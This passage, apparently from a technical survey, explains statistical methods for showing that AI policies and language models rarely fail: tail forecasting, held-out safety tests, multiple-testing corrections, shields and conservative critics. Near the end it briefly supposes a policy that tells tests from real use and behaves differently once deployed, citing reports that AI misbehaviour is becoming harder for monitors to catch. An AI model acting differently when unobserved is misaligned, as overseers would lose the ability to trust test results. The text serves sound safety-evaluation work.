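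The two models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking hundreds of events takes a lot of sampling. Their answers were at most 50 tokens long. An agent that works for hours produces far more tokens, and each one multiplies the weight by another ratio. The surrogates were also unusually informative, since raising the probability of a token leads directly to the event.

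### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

An evaluator who knows $f_*(x)$ for 1,000 queries may still need to know the worst value among 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate it from the highest risks in the test set. Let $Q(n)$ be the risk that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k},$$

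with positive constants $c$ and $k$. This is the same as assuming that $-\ln(-\ln f_*(x))$ has an exponential tail, the case in which the shape parameter from extreme value theory is zero. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest risks on the transformed scale and extends it.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a risk above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a risk above $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 queries would have a risk of about $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 a risk of about 1.7%.

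Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In the main tests, they measured risk as the probability that a model would write one specific answer, which they could compute without sampling. They compared the method with a baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries in the test set.

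| | Fit to the ten highest risks | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer can't tell in advance which group a forecast belongs to. Larger test sets reduced the error. For deployments of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from about 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

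The probability of one exact answer is only a proxy for harm, since the same information can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

The worst query is not the only concern. If a deployment receives queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

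$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_*(x_i)\big).$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, at least one failure is almost certain, even though no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this probability of at least one failure, using 1,000 test queries. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

Angell and colleagues combined a similar forecast with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first and probably contained other wordings of the same requests.

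Jones and colleagues' deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than their test sets, and both came from the same distribution. In real use, users may change their behaviour, and attackers adapt to the model. The forecast also works only if ordinary queries have some risk of causing the failure. Model A from the start of this section always fails on one input in a million and never on any other. A thousand test queries would almost certainly all have a risk of zero, so there would be nothing to extrapolate from.

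### Training a model against an estimate

A good estimator could also help to prevent failures, because a developer can train the model to reduce the estimate if it changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Wu and Hilton argue that this generalises adversarial training. With importance sampling, only failing inputs contribute to the estimate, so reducing a smooth version of it amounts to adversarial training, in which the developer searches for failing inputs and trains the model on them. This training inherits the same weakness, because failures that the search misses do not affect the update.

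Extrapolation from activations can give a positive estimate of the probability of failure even when no failing input is known. Training could then reduce the risk of failures that no search had found. This is the main reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in these methods, even though importance sampling did better in their tests.

They did not train a model in this way, but there is reason to expect that doing so would make the estimate less reliable. Training can lower the estimate either by lowering the true probability or by making the estimator underestimate it. Repeated updates would favour whichever is easier, much as an optimizer finds designs whose constraint violations a learned model underestimates.

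Training can lower the recombination method's estimate while raising the true probability of failure. Suppose a failure requires two internal signals to be high at once. Each is high for one input in 1,000, and they are independent, so both the estimate and the true probability are one in a million. Training then halves how often each signal is high, but when one is high, the other is now also high 2% of the time instead of 0.1%. Because the method still treats the signals as independent, its estimate falls to one in 4 million, while the true probability rises to one in 100,000. A sample of 65,000 inputs would contain no failures about half the time, so the developer could easily believe that the training had worked.

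A second estimator that was not used in training might reveal the problem, provided it does not make the same assumption. But if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes that check too, the second estimator becomes another training target.

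## Deciding whether a policy meets its constraint

A developer deciding whether to deploy a policy needs data that played no part in choosing it, because selection biases the estimate of the policy's cost.

### The held-out safety test

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build this separation into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character created by Isaac Asimov. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, $g$, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and an error allowance, $\delta$. For an expected-cost constraint, $g(\pi)=J_C(\pi)-d$. If $A(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns when it learns from data $D$, it must satisfy

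$$\Pr\big(g(A(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
2. Use $D_1$ to choose one candidate policy that should earn a high reward and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use $D_2$ to compute an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "no solution found".

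Step 2 can overfit $D_1$ badly without invalidating the test, because the test uses only $D_2$. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, suggests that the user can keep the existing policy when the algorithm finds no solution. An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would trivially satisfy the requirement, so a designer also has to consider how often an algorithm finds a useful solution.

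Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and the algorithm could change the policy only if a safety test gave high confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. The algorithm could find improvements with one to five months of data, and in 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common. A similar algorithm without the safety test often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

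The test is reliable only if its confidence bound is valid. Thomas and colleagues use either Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as roughly normal. They call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this sort, and their diabetes algorithm is one. In the running example, if ordinary costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, a t-test on 1,000 episodes without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of about 10.3. This is well below the limit of 25, but the true expected cost is 110. The t-test would approve this policy about 90% of the time, when its error rate should be at most 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 38,700, so the algorithm would return "no solution found".

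A test that passes an unsafe policy at most 5% of the time can still approve mostly unsafe policies if most candidates are unsafe. Suppose 99 of every 100 candidates are just over the limit and pass 5% of the time, while the remaining one is safe and passes half the time. Out of 10,000 candidates, 495 unsafe ones and 50 safe ones pass, so 91% of the approved policies are unsafe. A developer whose training method usually produces unsafe policies therefore needs a test with a much lower error rate.

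Repeated attempts also use up the 5% error allowance. If every policy is just over the limit, a developer who retrains after each failed test and collects new test data each time has a 51% chance of approving one within 14 attempts. The developer can keep the total chance of error to at most 5% by allowing 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and so on. In the running example, the first attempt then takes about 246,000 clean episodes instead of 200,000, and each later attempt takes about 46,000 more than the one before.

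Extending a run with no failures does not raise the bound's error rate. The bound is wrong only if a policy with failure rate $p$ gets through about $3/p$ episodes without failing. That happens 5% of the time, however often the evaluator recalculates the bound along the way.

### Testing several policies

In the earlier example of selection, a developer trained 20 policies that each caused a catastrophe in one of every 1,000 episodes. After 1,000 test episodes each, about seven had clean records. To keep the chance of any false approval at 5%, the developer can divide the allowance equally, so that each test has an error rate of 0.25%. This is the Bonferroni correction. It works because the probability that at least one test errs cannot exceed the sum of the separate error probabilities,

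$$20\times\frac{0.05}{20}=0.05,$$

as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. The tests don't have to be independent, so all 20 policies can face the same simulated conditions.

As before, the bound on the failure rate after a clean run rises from about $3/n$ to $6/n$. After 1,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.6%, which allows an expected cost of about 6,000. The developer should therefore reject all seven policies with clean records. Approving one at a limit of 25 would take about 400,000 clean episodes, and testing all 20 policies for that long would take 8 million. If the developer instead chooses one policy using separate data and tests only that one, the test takes 200,000 episodes.

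*Learn then Test* (2021) describes another option, fixed-sequence testing. The evaluator ranks the policies before seeing any test data, perhaps from most to least cautious. The evaluator then tests them in that order, using the full 5% allowance for each test and stopping at the first failure. The developer may deploy any policy that passed. A false approval can occur only if the first unsafe policy in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

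The result depends heavily on the order of testing. In the earlier case of ten safe policies and ten that use a dangerous shortcut, if the safe policies come first, all ten can pass, and testing will almost certainly stop at the first shortcut policy. If a shortcut policy comes first, testing will almost certainly stop there, and the developer has no policy that passed. To reduce this risk, *Learn then Test* also allows testing to start at several points in the sequence, dividing the allowance among those points instead of among all the policies.

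*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) applies such tests to the settings of trained models. It distinguishes between limiting the probability that any approved setting is unsafe and limiting the expected share of unsafe settings among those approved. The second requirement is weaker. It is a poor choice for a developer who will deploy only the approved policy with the highest reward, because that policy may well be unsafe if dangerous shortcuts earn more reward.

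An algorithm can also adjust how far a new policy departs from one already known to be safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine the two policies by the formula

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\propto\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)\big).$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from the safe policy toward the new one. The method estimates risk by reweighting data from the safe policy and adds an allowance for one further observation with the worst possible loss. It raises $\beta$ step by step, stopping before this total exceeds the limit. In an experiment on designing molecular sequences, more than 80% of the designs became infeasible without this control, while the method kept the infeasible share close to the chosen limit.

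Those failures were frequent. If the method treated each episode in the running example as one observation, it would stay at the safe policy until it had about 67,000 clean episodes, because it allows for a loss of 1,000,000. This is fewer than 200,000 because the guarantee is weaker, limiting only the average risk over all the samples the developer might have drawn. The guarantee also adds up to $\epsilon$ times the largest loss to the cost limit, where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ depends on any single observation. An $\epsilon$ of 1 in 100,000 would add up to 10 to a limit of 25.

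### Combining different kinds of evidence

An evaluator may have a clean sample, an importance-sampling estimate, a fitted tail and the results of a failure search, but cannot simply average them because they rest on different assumptions.

| Evidence | What it gives | What it assumes | Place in a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean plain sample | A loose upper bound on the failure rate | Independent episodes under deployment conditions | Yes |
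| Importance sampling with bounded weights | An upper bound, often tighter if failures are known | Correct probabilities for the altered conditions | Yes |
| Importance sampling without bounded weights | An estimate for the failures that the proposal reaches | Coverage of every important failure | Only with a proof of coverage |
| Fitted tail | An estimate of costs beyond the sample | One mechanism and the right curve | Only if the guarantee states the model as an assumption |
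| Failure search | Examples of failures | The failure is reproducible | Only to refute a claim of safety |

An evaluator with two valid upper bounds can use the lower one, but must divide the error allowance between them. If a 5% allowance is split evenly, a sample with no catastrophes needs 23% more episodes to give the same bound as it would with the full 5%. Dietrich and colleagues' bound for importance sampling also requires probability densities that the evaluator can compute, and starting conditions that all lie within the set under test.

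Bounds on the rates of different kinds of failure can be added to bound the overall rate. Suppose the developer in the running example retrains the policy to handle the sensor fault, which occurs in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. The new policy then completes 1,000 episodes with the fault without a catastrophe. With 97.5% confidence, the fault leads to a catastrophe at most 0.37% of the time, which adds at most 0.037 in 100,000 to the overall rate. The cost limit allows 1.5 in 100,000, so nearly all of it remains for other failures.

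The developer still has to show that those other failures, including any that nobody has thought of, are rare. At the same confidence, this takes about 252,000 clean episodes under ordinary conditions. If an engineering analysis proved that only the sensor fault could cause a catastrophe, 19 clean episodes with the fault would be enough.

A fitted tail can help the developer decide where to look for failures, and a high estimate is a good reason to delay deployment. But the developer should not use the fit to reduce the number of clean episodes required by a test meant to hold for any cost distribution. If a search finds a failure, the developer must reject or repair the policy. A repaired policy is a new policy, so the run of clean episodes has to start again.

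### Untested conditions and the scale of deployment

All the bounds describe the conditions of the test. If a share $\epsilon$ of deployed episodes are of a kind that the test never included, the failure rate in deployment is

$$p_{\text{deployed}}=(1-\epsilon)\,p_{\text{test}}+\epsilon\,p_{\text{new}},$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the failure rate in the untested episodes. Suppose a very large test correctly finds a failure rate of one in a million. If 0.1% of deployed episodes are of an untested kind and 10% of those fail, they add

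$$0.001\times0.1=\frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The true rate is then about 100 times the measured one, and more testing under the original conditions would not change this.

An evaluator who knows nothing about $p_{\text{new}}$ must assume that it could be 1. To claim a failure rate of one in a million, the evaluator must therefore show that untested conditions are rarer than one in a million. Three million recorded episodes from an existing system, with no untested conditions among them, would support this. But a new policy may steer the system into conditions that the old one avoided. Prinster and colleagues warn that their guarantee requires stable conditions and that a shift may require recalibration.

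The policy may also behave differently during a test than in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of advanced models indicate that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This could make such a difference harder to notice. If the policy could tell tests from real use and behaved differently in real use, every deployed episode would be of an untested kind, and $\epsilon$ would be 1.

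The decision also depends on how many episodes are planned. With a catastrophe rate of $p$, a deployment of $N$ episodes causes $Np$ catastrophes on average. In the running example, a policy with a catastrophe rate of 1.5 in 100,000 just meets the cost limit of 25. Over a million episodes, it would cause an average of 15 catastrophes, with a combined cost of 15 million. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of no catastrophe in a million episodes would need a rate of about 5 in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low takes about 58 million episodes without a catastrophe.

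Releasing the policy gradually reduces the risk. If the first stage has one tenth as many episodes as the clean test, the $3/n$ bound limits the expected number of catastrophes in that stage to 0.3. Each clean stage extends the run, so the next can be 10% larger. Starting from 200,000 test episodes, the total would reach a million after 17 clean stages. The release episodes are better evidence than simulated ones because they come from real conditions, but any failure in them is a real catastrophe.

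### Capping the cost of a catastrophe

It is often easier to limit the damage than to prove that a catastrophe is extremely rare. A speed limiter can reduce the damage from a crash, and a trading system can restrict the size of each order. If a catastrophe in the running example can cost at most 10,000 instead of 1,000,000, the policy meets its limit when

$$10+10{,}000\,p\le25,$$

or when $p$ is at most 0.15%. Showing this takes about 2,000 clean episodes, compared with about 200,000 before. The original policy, which has a catastrophe rate of 1 in 10,000, would now have an expected cost of 11 and an 82% chance of passing.

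| Requirement | Clean episodes without the cap | Clean episodes with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 25 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| CVaR at level 0.99 of at most 25 | 60 million | 600,000 |
| Cost above 25 in at most 1 in 100,000 episodes | 300,000 | 300,000 |

*The calculations use 95% confidence and assume that ordinary costs average 10 and never exceed 20.*

The cap doesn't help meet the chance constraint because it doesn't change how often catastrophes happen. It also has to limit the real damage. Clipping recorded costs at 10,000 would give the same numbers as a real cap, but the catastrophe's true cost would still be 1,000,000.

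A cap can fail as well. If it fails in 1% of catastrophes, the average cost of a catastrophe is

$$0.99\times10{,}000+0.01\times1{,}000{,}000=19{,}900,$$

and the test needs about 4,000 clean episodes. That is still a fiftieth of the original number. The calculation becomes much less favourable if the same fault can both cause the catastrophe and disable the cap, so engineers need to check that the two are separate.

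### Shields that block actions

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that it classes as unsafe. A classical shield uses a model of the environment to block every action that could eventually lead to a bad state. If that model is right, the agent never reaches such a state. But as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, a classical shield blocks an action even when it is very unlikely to lead to a bad state, so it may block most of the agent's possible actions.

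A common alternative is a shield that blocks an action only if it raises the probability of failure by more than a set factor. Each action may pass this test while the risks add up. If the shield permits an extra 0.1% risk at each of 100 steps, the episode can fail almost 10% of the time. Heck and colleagues show that such shields do not guarantee any limit on the overall failure probability.

They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without restricting some safe policies. Suppose an agent must fail in at most half of its episodes. In each episode it enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a risky action that always causes failure. A policy that takes the risky action in only one of the rooms fails half the time, so it meets the limit. But if the shield permits the risky action in both rooms, a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield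 must therefore block the action in at least one room, which restricts the safe policy that takes it only there.

Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep the overall guarantee and become more permissive as they record more histories and actions. In experiments, the version that learns while the agent operates was significantly more permissive than other safe shields. Its main weakness is that it can require a very large set of records.

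These guarantees all depend on the assumed model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model during training and updates the shield along with the policy. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield can keep its safety requirement for every model in a set of possible ones, which protects against errors in the estimated probabilities as long as the set contains the true model. If an action has led to no catastrophe in 1,000 trials, the set should still include catastrophe probabilities of up to 0.3%, because treating unseen outcomes as impossible would exclude the danger that the shield should prevent.

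Other shields require less prior knowledge but learn from real mistakes. Shperberg and colleagues' shield forbids actions that have already proved catastrophic. They tested it in a grid world where lava appeared in about 6% of episodes, in any of roughly $2\times10^{25}$ arrangements. The shielded agent never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Ten agents sharing a shield learned the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate shields. Two risk-averse agents made fewer mistakes overall, but only because they almost never moved.

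The experiment was designed to prevent agents from applying what they learned in one arrangement to another, so each new kind of mistake had to happen once before the shield could block it.

### Conservative cost models

Conservative critics try to avoid some of these first mistakes by overestimating danger. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic $Q_C(s,a)$ to predict the probability of failure after an action. Training minimises

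$$\text{prediction error}-\kappa\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ controls the amount of caution. The second term raises the predicted danger of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. Unfamiliar actions therefore tend to look more dangerous. Before acting, the agent draws up to 100 possible actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none is below the safety threshold.

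In simulated tasks with robot arms, a walking robot and vehicles, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. It needs no model of the environment, only a signal when a failure occurs. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without earlier data has to fail a few times to receive that signal. Even when the researchers set the permitted failure probability to zero, failures continued early in training because the critic was still inaccurate.

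The main comparison used a limit of 3%, which is 300 times the catastrophe rate in the running example. The theoretical bound on failures includes an error term for estimating the failure rate from a finite sample, so it still depends on having enough episodes. If the sensor fault is equally likely whatever the agent does, overestimating the risk of some actions cannot prevent it.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, let the first failures happen in simulators or other practice environments, where they do no harm. Their method, CARL, trains several models to predict both what an action will do and whether it will lead to a catastrophe. In a new environment, it chooses the sequence of actions $A$ with the highest value of

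$$R(A)-\lambda\,g(A),$$

where $R(A)$ is the predicted reward, $g(A)$ is the predicted risk of catastrophe and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Another version needs no labels for catastrophic states and instead judges each sequence by the worst half of its predicted rewards.

CARL earned higher rewards with fewer catastrophic failures than the comparison methods on tasks such as driving a wider car or handling larger balls than it had practiced with. In a pole-balancing task, the practice poles were 0.4 to 0.8 units long, while the test poles ranged from 0.3 to 2.5. The method can therefore cope with some conditions outside its experience, but the practice environments must vary in relevant ways. For example, varying the pole's length would not prepare the agent for a sensor fault absent from practice.
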